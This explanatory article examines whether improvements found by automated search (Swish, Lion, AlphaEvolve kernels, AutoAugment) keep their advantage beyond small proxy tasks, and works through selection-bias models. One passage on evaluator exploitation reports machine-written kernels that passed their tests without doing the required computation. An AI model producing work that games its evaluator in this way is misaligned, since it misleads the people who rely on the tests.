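# Do machine-discovered improvements to neural network training and algorithms generalise?

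## What does it mean for a machine-found improvement to generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training sets those values from examples. People designed most of the methods used in training by hand. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used computers to search for better ones, and these searches have found new activation functions, optimizers, network designs, chip-level code and mathematical algorithms. Nearly all of the searches judged their candidates on small tests that needed little computing time. A discovery generalises if it keeps its advantage on a task, model, scale or machine that the search did not use. This is usually called transfer.

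### The parts of a training run

Training repeats one short cycle many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error and works out the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update, and the computer subtracts the update from the weights. The standard optimizer, AdamW, stores a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. In the simplified form that Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, took as the starting point of a search, the rule is

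update = η · (m / √v + λw)

where w is the weight, η the learning rate (roughly, the size of the step) and λ a small constant that pulls weights towards zero. Everything to the right of the equals sign is open to change. The search ended in an optimizer called Lion, which drops v altogether and keeps only the sign of an averaged gradient.

A neural network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a non-linear activation function. Without this function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. For years the default activation function was ReLU, max(x, 0). The network's architecture is the number and kinds of layers and how they are connected. Kernels are low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or a TPU (Google's AI chip).

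A new kernel should change only the time and energy needed to compute a network's outputs, not the outputs themselves. A new optimizer, activation function or architecture changes what the network learns, and the only way to find out whether it helps is to train a network with it.

### How the searches work

Every search of this kind proposes candidates, scores them and uses the scores to guide the next proposals. The search space is the set of candidates it can propose, and fitness is the score it is designed to raise. Three main search methods have been used, and they differ mostly in where the candidates come from.

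Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used reinforcement learning, in which a controller shifts towards choices that led to high rewards. They built formulas from units of the form b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂)), where a two-input function such as addition or multiplication combines the outputs of two one-input functions, such as a square or a sine. They could try every combination for a single unit, but repeating the unit several times gave around 10¹² possibilities, so they used a small recurrent network as the controller to generate each formula one component at a time. For each formula, they trained a new "child" network and used its accuracy on images held out from training as the controller's reward. This search produced the function they named Swish. AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 system for matrix multiplication, also used reinforcement learning. According to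 Chen and Jiang (2026) in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, each of its actions corresponds to one basic multiplication, and the reward favours algorithms that need few of them.

Evolutionary search over programs doesn't require training a controller. Chen and colleagues represented optimizers as sequences of statements that draw on 45 mathematical functions, and kept a population of about 1,000 such programs, starting from AdamW. In each cycle, the search picks two programs at random, copies the better one and mutates the copy by inserting a statement, deleting one or altering an argument. The mutated copy then replaces the oldest program in the population. Mutations are random, and most are wasted. In runs of 300,000 programs, about 89% of the new ones computed the same thing as an earlier program. Selection guides the search towards better programs. Without it, the best of more than two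 million programs sampled at random was still clearly worse than AdamW.

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a language model writes the mutations. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's successor to its earlier FunSearch. The user supplies an initial program, which must run but can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may rewrite. The user also supplies an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

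1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, and a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions for proposing changes and any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model answers with edits, each of which pairs a passage of existing code with its replacement. In the 2025 version a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept up the flow of candidates while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.
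4. The system applies the edits and runs the resulting child program through the evaluators. It can start with small, easy tests, so that only promising children reach the expensive ones.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores, and the next round begins.

The database has to keep improving the best programs without letting the whole collection turn into copies of one of them. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods to do this. An island model keeps several populations separate and occasionally moves their best members between them. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by some trait, such as length, and has them compete only within their cell. For example, *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), which adapts AlphaEvolve to shortening prompts, uses six islands, each with 48 cells laid out by code complexity and compression ratio.

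Because the language model's edits are usually sensible code, the search needs far fewer of them. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, so scoring one candidate can take on the order of 100 compute-hours. The evolutionary part still contributes, since results on both problems the team tried got markedly worse when they switched it off and gave the model the same initial program every time.

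It is less clear how much human work such a run takes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and needed, on average, no more than a few hours to set one up. They also found that an expert in the problem always got much better results than a non-expert. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. These findings are compatible because problems from the mathematical literature, unlike most engineering goals, often come with a score already defined.

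### Why searches use small tests

Chen and colleagues scored 20,000 to 30,000 programs in each search, each with a training run of at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip. They wanted to use the winner in runs that could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips, and nobody can score 20,000 candidates at that size. The small stand-in is the proxy task, the intended use is the target task, and the problem of transfer arises from the differences between them. Ramachandran and colleagues, whose proxy was a small image network trained for 10,000 steps on thumbnail-sized pictures, warned that the winners might only suit small networks.

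The gap between what a search measures and what people want from its result varies by problem. A search for kernels can time the real operation on the real chip, so the remaining doubt is mostly about other input sizes and other chips. A search for a geometric arrangement may have no gap, since the evaluator measures the same object that the mathematician wants. The gap is widest for optimizers, activation functions and architectures, because people want them to produce a better large network after long training, and a 20-minute run gives only a rough estimate of that.

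### Directions in which a result can travel

It helps to keep apart several things that "generalise" can mean.

The change in setting that gets the most attention is scale, meaning a larger model, more data or a longer training run. Architecture is a separate matter, because a function that suits one arrangement of layers may not suit another of the same size. The data and the task can also change, as when a method found on images is applied to text.

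Hardware matters most for kernels. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to choose tile sizes, the dimensions of the blocks into which a kernel divides a large matrix multiplication. The best choice depends on which shapes the chip's matrix unit handles most efficiently, the chip's memory capacity and details of the compiler. A rule that does well on one chip reflects that chip's properties, and there's little reason to expect another chip to share them.

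The last direction is combination with other improvements. Two changes may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds little. Lion beat AdamW by about two percentage points on one image model, but by only 0.65 points when Chen and colleagues trained the same model with strong data augmentation (random distortions of the training images). A laboratory that already uses many refinements should expect the smaller kind of gain.

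These directions also tend to change together. Larger models are usually trained on different data, with bigger batches and on newer chips, so when a discovery's benefit shrinks at scale, it can be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### Forms of discovery

A search can return very different kinds of thing, and how a discovery fails depends a good deal on which kind it is.

A formula such as Swish is a line of code that anyone can read and drop into another network, where it will almost certainly run. When it fails to generalise, it typically makes no difference or makes results slightly worse. A program such as an optimizer is longer and carries over more unneeded parts from its proxy task. The raw winner in the Lion search contained an arcsine, a clipping step and a hyperbolic cosine that did nothing useful. Chen and colleagues removed them by hand, so the published optimizer is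 partly their work. They expected simpler programs to generalise better, though they call this an intuition.

A learned optimizer can't be cleaned up in this way. It is a neural network that outputs the updates, and nobody can remove the part that fits only the small tasks it was trained on. Chen and colleagues say that optimizers of this type work poorly on much larger models and much longer training runs, though they were promoting a rival approach.

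A mathematical identity is always true. For example, Novikov and colleagues report a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969, and it works for every such pair of matrices. It may not be useful in practice, because fewer multiplications don't guarantee a shorter running time. A single construction applies more narrowly. An arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in eleven dimensions sets a permanent lower bound for that dimension, but mathematicians can learn little from it about twelve dimensions.

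### Three kinds of evidence

The researchers who discover an improvement run the first transfer trials, and often the largest, since few outsiders have the same hardware. Ramachandran and colleagues tested eight of their new functions in three other image networks and judged that six had generalised. Novikov and colleagues collected the input sizes that users of a kernel needed, used half of them in the search and tested the result on the rest. Such trials are good at exposing a discovery that works only on its proxy task, but they are less reliable for measuring the size of the advantage, because the people who report it also chose the tasks and set up the method used for comparison.

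This is why independent trials against a tuned baseline carry more weight. A tuned baseline is the standard method with its settings chosen as carefully as those of the new one. The tuning matters because a search adjusts settings as it goes, so a gain that looks like a new idea may be little more than better constants. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems modelled on AlphaEvolve and found that the most frequent kind of edit was a change of numerical settings. As a control, they took a single program from the middle of a run and tuned only its constants, to see how much of the final gain this recovered. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on their own search by giving AdamW four times the search's computing power to tune its constants alone. The search still won clearly, though only on the proxy task.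 Outsiders can rarely afford the largest runs, however, so a null result from an independent trial may not settle what happens at that scale.

Adoption is the hardest test to fake. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centres for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system, and a company does not normally keep such a rule if it loses money. But adoption is weak evidence of what would have happened without the discovery. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently. A lack of adoption is ambiguous too. Ramachandran and colleagues thought that practitioners stayed with ReLU because its rivals' gains were inconsistent across models, which would mean that the gains did not transfer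 reliably, but habit may also have played a part.

### A general finding or a general search method

Claims about generality often confuse how widely a search method applies with how widely its results apply. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as applicable to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can check. This claim is about the search method, and would hold even if each result worked only in the setting where it was found, as long as people could run the search again in each new setting.

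The tile sizes are a small example of this difference. Engineers already had automatic tuners that search for good sizes, but a tuner must search again whenever the input shape changes. AlphaEvolve was used to write a rule that picks good sizes for any shape. The tuner is a general method whose individual results each apply to one shape, while the rule is itself a more general finding, at least for that kernel on those chips.

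Georgiev and colleagues faced the same choice in mathematics. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for one good object, such as the best packing of eleven shapes, within a fixed time such as 100 seconds. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so the run produces a chain of specialised programs and a solution for eleven shapes. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves the problem for every n, and the program is scored on its average performance over many values of n. They describe this mode as more challenging, but say it also produced some of their most exciting results. One was a method for constructing small Kakeya sets (sets of points that contain a line in every direction) in three dimensions that works for every prime number of the form 4k + 1. Good scores on a finite list of primes could not establish that the method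 works for all of them, and a second AI system, Deep Think, supplied the proof.

Whether local findings are a disappointment depends on how much work it takes to search again. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to outside customers, who supply their own code and measures of success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns computation on data that stays encrypted, the workflow also began with expert instructions, a seed program and an evaluator for the task. A method that finds a new local answer everywhere may be worth as much as one universal discovery if this preparation takes an afternoon, but not if it takes months. Scoring candidates also takes time, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the evaluator is often more of a bottleneck than the language model.

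Whoever sets up the search can partly control whether it finds a local or a general improvement. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a program that would work across a wide range of n, so they showed AlphaEvolve its best earlier solutions only for small n. This restriction made the programs generalise better.

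## Why can a search's winner fail outside its proxy task?

A search keeps the highest-scoring candidate out of hundreds or thousands. Part of that candidate's score reflects how well it does the task people care about, and the rest comes from luck or from traits that help only on the small proxy task. Picking the highest score favours candidates with a lot of luck and many such traits, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

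### A model of selection

Suppose every candidate has a proxy score, which the search can see, and a target score, which it can't. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so an average candidate scores 0 and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average. The correlation between the two scores is r. A candidate with proxy score x then has an expected target score of r·x. If the search keeps the best of N candidates by proxy score,

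expected proxy score of the winner = m(N)

expected target score of the winner = r · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from the distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for m(N), which a computer can evaluate.

| Candidates tried | Winner's proxy score | Its target score if r = 0.5 | Its target score if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
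| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

Lengthening a search brings diminishing returns. With r = 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 0.37 to the target score, and the next 9,000 candidates add only 0.31. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* illustrates this with an upper bound of √(2 ln N) on the expected maximum. Even with a million candidates, the winner's expected proxy score would therefore be below 5.3. Here, a better proxy helps more than a longer search, since 100 candidates with r = 0.8 do slightly better than 10,000 with r = 0.5.

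When each score is measured in its own standard deviations, the proxy score overstates the winner's gain by a factor of 1/r, where r is the correlation between proxy and true scores. This factor is 2 for r = 0.5 and 1.25 for r = 0.8, however long the search runs. The overstatement is worse if both scores are in the same units, such as percentage points of accuracy, and the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, because the noise makes the measured scores more spread out than the true ones. The real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then s²/(s² + e²), where s² is the variance of the true scores and e² that of the noise. This share equals r², so with r = 0.5 only a quarter of the lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that animal and plant breeders use the same equation to predict how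 much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will show.

Shrinkage alone can make the winner worse than the standard method on the target task, because the standard method is usually much better than the average candidate. Suppose the standard method scores 2 standard deviations above that average on both tasks. The best of 1,000 candidates then beats it by 1.24 standard deviations on the proxy task. On the target task, the winner is ahead by 0.59 if r = 0.8, but behind by 0.38 if r = 0.5. It is realistic to assume that most candidates are worse than the method they are meant to replace. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current one.

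### Why more search can make the result worse

In this model the winner's expected target score always rises with N, although the score in a single run can fall when a lucky candidate replaces a better one. In some searches, however, performance on larger held-out tasks falls steadily while fitness on the proxy task keeps rising. This is called meta-overfitting, and Chen and colleagues saw it in the search that produced Lion.

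*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) rules out well-behaved noise as the only problem in a related setting, where researchers optimise a language model against a learned stand-in for a more trusted score. If such noise were the only problem, the trusted score would rise whenever the stand-in's score rose, but in the experiments it did not always do so.

The link between proxy and target may hold only for ordinary candidates. Familiar optimizers that reduce the error quickly in the first 20 minutes may well tend to have a low final error too. But a search might find one whose steps are so large that it improves a lot early on and then never settles. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and compares it to extrapolating beyond the data. It is harder to anticipate than ordinary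 shrinkage because the change can be sharp.

The harm from selecting on a proxy also depends on how the goal and the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy score as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, selecting on the proxy does little harm. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates. A moderately high proxy score may then reflect real quality, but an extremely high one almost always comes from an extreme discrepancy. A longer search finds more of these extreme scores, so it can do worse than a short one.

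### Noise and flawed tests

Differences between the proxy task and the target task lower the correlation r. Noise in the proxy scores lowers it too, because the same network reaches a slightly different accuracy when trained from different random starting weights. If a noise-free proxy score would have correlation ρ with the target, and a share h² of the variance in measured scores comes from real differences between candidates, then r = ρ·h. Repeating the measurement brings h closer to 1, which can raise r to at most ρ. Raising ρ requires a different proxy task.

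Hu and Tang isolated the effect of noise. In each round, the language model proposed four new instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, fixed set of questions. They then scored the final version on 600 other questions of the same kind. Its score on the selection set was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when that set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. A model of selection much like the one above, adjusted for errors that candidates share, gave an average overstatement of 9.0 points for the first accepted change with 16 questions. The observed average was 9.1, though the model's estimates were off by several points in individual settings. GEPA, an existing tool for optimising prompts, also overstated its gains. With 16 questions, it reported a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' queries, but the real gain was about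 1 point.

Noise affects the choice of training settings as well as prompts. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) re-analysed published records of searches over settings such as the learning rate. They looked at runs in which tuning had achieved at least a small real improvement at some point. In about 60% of these, the final choice was as good on test data as any earlier leader. In about 10%, it was worse than the first setting tried. They call it overtuning when the final choice does worse on test data than an earlier leader, and use "meta-overfitting" only for the gap between the validation score and the test score. Overtuning ranged from almost none in one collection of records to more than half of the runs in others.

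A winner can also fail because of evaluator exploitation, which means using a flaw in the evaluator to raise the measured score without doing the task better. Some searched activation functions used statistics of the whole batch of examples, and some machine-written kernels passed their tests without doing the required computation. Repeated measurement doesn't expose such candidates, because they score well every time. A larger search is more likely to find an exploit. One that occurs in one candidate in 5,000 will probably not appear among 100 candidates but very likely will among 20,000.

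### AutoAugment and RandAugment

The clearest example of a mismatch between proxy and target comes from data augmentation, where distortions such as rotations or colour changes give a network more varied training images. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to search for good combinations of distortions, called policies. Each policy contained five pairs of distortions, and each distortion had one of 16 types, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities of being applied. There were therefore (16 × 10 × 11)¹⁰, or about 2.9 × 10³², possible policies, and the search tried about 15,000 of them on each dataset.

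To save computation, AutoAugment scored each candidate data-augmentation policy by training a small network on a fraction of the data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, it used 4,000 of the 50,000 training images. For ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, it used 6,000 images from 120 classes. The searches still took about 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

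The policies still helped when transferred to other datasets. The one found on the ImageNet subset reduced errors on five other image collections, for example from 6.4% to 5.2% on car models. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the searched policy also did better than random policies from the same search space. The error was 3.9% with standard augmentation, 3.1% on average with random policies and 2.6% with the searched policy.

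A year later, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) showed in *RandAugment* that the strength of the distortions had not been right for larger tasks. They trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 at a range of strengths, averaging the results over 20 random starts. The wider the network, the stronger the best distortion. With the network fixed, the best strength also rose with the number of training images, which they varied over eight sizes. This was a surprise, since small datasets are usually thought to need more augmentation. One explanation they offer is that heavy distortion drowns out the signal when there are few images. These results mean that a search with a small network and few images will choose distortions that are too weak for a large network and many images.

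The replacement, RandAugment, picks distortions at random from a list of 14. It has two settings, the number of distortions per image and a single strength for all of them. With only about 100 possible combinations, the researchers could try a few directly on the target task. The best strength was 9 for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 17 for the larger EfficientNet-B5.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy, standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
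|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

AutoAugment's gain shrank from 1.3 points on ResNet-50 to 0.1 and 0.4 points on the larger networks, while RandAugment kept more of its gain. The first two columns come from earlier papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point could partly reflect how each team trained its networks. The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence.

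The idea of using many varied distortions carried over to large networks, but the particular strengths did not. That is a bad sign for LLM-driven searches, in which Pelleriti and colleagues found that changes to numerical settings are the most common edit. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a more recent example of the same problem. Switching off mixup, which blends pairs of training images, added 0.68 points of accuracy for a network with 5.8 million weights on CIFAR-10. For a network with 22 million weights on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, switching it on added 0.77 points. Both the network and the data changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. The AI research agent had reused its old settings and did not notice that they needed retesting until a person prompted it.

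### How well small runs rank large ones

Most of the recent evidence concerns the choice of training data for language models, where laboratories routinely use small runs to decide what goes into large ones. A common measure is the share of pairs of options that the small runs put in the right order. In the normal model this share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so r = 0.5 corresponds to 67% of pairs and r = 0.8 to 80%. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of text, with three random seeds, and found that results from models with 150 million parameters (weights) correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for models with a billion in about 80% of pairs. So r = 0.8, the higher of the two correlations in the worked example, is a reasonable guess for a decent proxy, at least for choosing training data.

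Later results range from much better to much worse. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), a formula fitted to 512 mixtures of text, each tested on a model with a million parameters, predicted the ranking of 64 mixtures at a billion parameters with a rank correlation of 0.975. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), which tested how often to repeat a limited dataset during training, reports that a ranking reversed over a much smaller change in model size. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower error than 24. At 80 million, 24 was better, by a wide margin compared with the differences between the best settings. The ranking itself depends on model size, so measuring the small model more precisely would not have helped.

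My best guess is that the contrast has to do with memorisation, but the pattern resembles the one in augmentation. A setting that controls how intensively training uses limited data seems to depend on model size more than the choice of sources does.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that part of the disagreement comes from how people run the small models. They ranked 23 datasets with a model of 125 million parameters and compared the result with a billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. At a common learning rate the two rankings disagreed badly, and a slight change in the learning rate was enough to reverse the order of two versions of one dataset. At a learning rate at least 30 times smaller, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. Their explanation starts from the effect of a single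 training step on the validation error:

change in error ≈ −η · (g_val · g) + (η²/2) · gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H a matrix that describes how the validation error curves. When η is tiny, only the first term matters, which measures how well the training data move the model in a direction that reduces validation error. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can outweigh the first and change the ranking.

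The choice of score matters too. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that small models do no better than chance on some benchmarks, so their scores there contain no information about the ranking. *DataDecide* avoided this problem on several benchmarks by measuring the probability that a model assigns to an answer, which changes smoothly even when the model rarely gets the answer right.

These figures probably make the proxies used in searches look better than they are. They cover whole sets of options, including poor ones that are easy to tell apart, whereas a search has to order the few best candidates correctly. They also provide little evidence about optimizers or activation functions, which change the training process itself.

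### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a meta-validation task, a task held out from the search and used to choose among its candidates. It requires extra runs, and its score also becomes inflated once people select on it, so an unbiased final figure needs another untouched test. Hu and Tang scored only the starting and final versions on 64 fresh questions, which took a tenth of the search's nominal budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Holding data back can do harm when data are scarce. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 118 datasets in which a separate selection set made the chosen settings worse.

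Running each candidate with several seeds reduces noise but leaves less computing power for new candidates, so some repetition helps but too much hurts. Suppose the noise-free proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, half the variance in single measurements is noise, and the budget allows 1,000 runs. Testing 1,000 candidates once gives r = 0.57 and an expected target score of 1.83. Testing 250 candidates four times each raises r to 0.72 and the target score to 2.02. Testing 100 candidates ten times each lowers the score to 1.91.

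Staged selection runs the larger tests only on the candidates that did best in smaller ones, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion. In the normal model with r = 0.5, the candidate that does best on the proxy task out of 1,000 has an expected target score of 1.62. If researchers instead run the top ten on the target task and keep the best, the expected score rises to about 2.7. Another 9,000 proxy runs would raise it far less. If a target run takes 100 times as much compute as a proxy run, those ten runs double the compute used by the search. For the largest language models the ratio is much higher, so the final stage usually has to use runs much smaller than the target.

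Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but none reliably beat keeping whatever scored better. A standard significance test rejected so many real improvements that the search missed out on 7 to 12 points of accuracy on one task. Even a larger set of questions, which made the reported scores far more accurate, improved the actual results on only some tasks.

Simplifying the winner or limiting the search space leaves fewer details that can fit the proxy task by accident. RandAugment did both, and so needed little enough compute to be tuned on the target task. But its designers knew what to keep because earlier, larger searches had shown that variety was the main benefit, and a narrow search space rules out anything its designers didn't think of. RandAugment was also slightly less accurate in some cases. On object detection, AutoAugment scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher with a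 policy that included operations made for that task and took about 15,000 GPU-hours to find, while RandAugment was tuned by trying six settings.

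## Did Swish and other searched activation functions hold up?

Activation functions are a fairly clean test of transfer because a formula has few settings that might be wrong for a new network. Swish, the best-known activation function found by search, kept a small advantage over ReLU in nearly every network its discoverers tried, and many open language models now use it. But people had already designed the basic formula by hand, and most of the benefit in language models seems to come from a different hand-designed component.

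### From one small network to three larger ones

Ramachandran and colleagues searched formulas built from 25 one-input functions and 10 two-input functions, which allow at most 6,250 formulas with a single unit. They scored each formula on ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, using images from CIFAR-10. The best formulas were short, with one or two units, and nearly all fed the raw input x directly into the last operation, as ReLU, max(x, 0), does. Formulas that used division mostly did badly because their outputs explode when the denominator is close to zero.

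They then put eight of the top formulas into three larger networks and trained each one five times on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The table shows each formula's change in median CIFAR-100 accuracy relative to ReLU, in percentage points. ReLU scored 74.2%, 77.8% and 83.7% on the three networks. Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Function | ResNet-164 | Wide ResNet | DenseNet |
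|---|---|---|---|
| x·σ(βx) (Swish) | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| max(x, σ(x)) | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| cos(x) − x | +1.0 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| arctan(x)² − x | +1.0 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| max(x, tanh(x)) | +0.6 | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| min(x, sin(x)) | −0.8 | −0.7 | −9.4 |
| sinc(x) + x | −8.1 | −9.5 | −15.8 |
| x·arcsinh(x)² | −21.4 | −7.2 | −15.6 |

The last two failed to generalise, scoring 7 to 21 points below ReLU, although both had been among the best on the proxy task. Ramachandran and colleagues counted the other six as having generalised, which is generous because only Swish and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all six combinations of network and dataset. In DenseNet, min(x, sin(x)) trailed ReLU by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by 9.4 points on CIFAR-100, so changing the dataset exposed a weakness that changing the network had not.

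The team chose Swish for further testing because early experiments suggested it generalised better, even though max(x, σ(x)) did better on CIFAR-100 in two of the three networks. The larger networks therefore served as a rough validation step for choosing a function, so the fairest evidence for Swish comes from the trials that followed.

### ImageNet and translation

Swish is defined as

f(x) = x · σ(βx)

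where β is either a fixed constant or a value that the network learns. At β = 0 the function is x/2, a straight line. As β grows, the sigmoid turns into a sharp switch between 0 and 1, and the function approaches ReLU. At β = 1 the curve dips below zero for negative inputs, to about −0.28, and then climbs back towards zero. ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative input.

Ramachandran and colleagues tried Swish in five ImageNet networks and a 12-layer translation model. On ImageNet they tried at least three learning rates for every function and kept the best, so the baselines had some tuning. The networks' designers had chosen the other settings with ReLU in mind, which if anything put Swish at a disadvantage. The image rows below show accuracy in per cent. The translation row shows BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, averaged over four English–German test sets.

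| Model | ReLU | Swish, learned β | Swish, β = 1 | GELU | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
| English–German translation | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 25.5 |

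Swish's gain over ReLU ranges from 2.2 points on MobileNet to 0.1 on Inception-v4. (The paper's abstract gives a gain of 0.9 points for Mobile NASNet-A, but the average of the three runs supports the 1.4 in its main text.) The two networks with large gains are both small and designed for phones. In translation, Swish with a learned β was no better than ReLU on average, while the version with β = 1 was slightly better.

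Swish beat ReLU on all nine models, including the three from the CIFAR trials. That would be very unlikely if the two were equally good, but in this tally a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 2.2. Hand-designed rivals also did well. PReLU, a version of ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs, equalled Swish on MobileNet.

Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth relative of ReLU. It equalled Swish on two of the Inception networks and beat it on a third, so someone who had tested only large image networks might reasonably have recommended it. But in translation it scored almost 4 BLEU points below ReLU, and trying another learning rate did not fix this. Swish had no comparable failure, which is stronger evidence for it than the size of its gains.

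### How much of Swish was new

With β = 1, Swish is the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiL, now usually SiLU), which Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had already proposed for reinforcement learning. Swish is also close to GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), a year before the search. GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Φ has almost the same S-shape as a sigmoid, so the two curves nearly coincide. Ramachandran and colleagues compare GELU to Swish with β = 1.4, and a common approximation of GELU uses β = 1.702.

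The search's main addition to SiLU was the adjustable β, which made little difference. Learning β helped slightly on Mobile NASNet-A and hurt slightly in translation. The values Mobile NASNet-A learned lay between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1, where Swish is the same as the hand-designed SiLU. Swish was also easy to find because one of the search space's ten two-input functions was σ(x₁)·x₂, so a single unit with inputs βx and x gives Swish.

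The function's advantage is still probably not an accident of one proxy task, because two groups of researchers and a search that made no use of their papers arrived at nearly the same curve. But the rediscovery is weak evidence that machines find things people would miss.

Designers of image networks adopted Swish quickly. In 2019, EfficientNet used it, and MobileNetV3 used a version called HardSwish, which replaces the sigmoid with straight segments that need little computation on a phone. *Gompertz Linear Units* (Das, Safari and colleagues, 2025) still describes Swish and GELU as the state-of-the-art alternatives to ReLU.

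A recent outside comparison was much less favourable. In *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures*, Arun Prakash A (2026) tested ten standard functions as baselines for a new one, using four small networks and four image datasets. SiLU did worse than ReLU in 15 of the 16 combinations. In a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it reached 70.5%, against 74.5% for ReLU. The networks had only about 100,000 weights, and all functions shared one learning rate. Ramachandran and colleagues had advised a slightly lower learning rate for Swish than for ReLU, so part of the gap may come from the shared rate. The advantage of Swish over ReLU seems to depend on the network and how people train it.

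### The gate in SwiGLU

Most people who use Swish today use it inside a gated layer. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, contains feed-forward layers that multiply the input x by a matrix W₁, apply an activation function f and multiply the result by a second matrix W₂. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) tried versions with a third matrix, V:

standard layer: W₂ · f(W₁x)

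gated layer: W₂ · (f(W₁x) ⊗ Vx)

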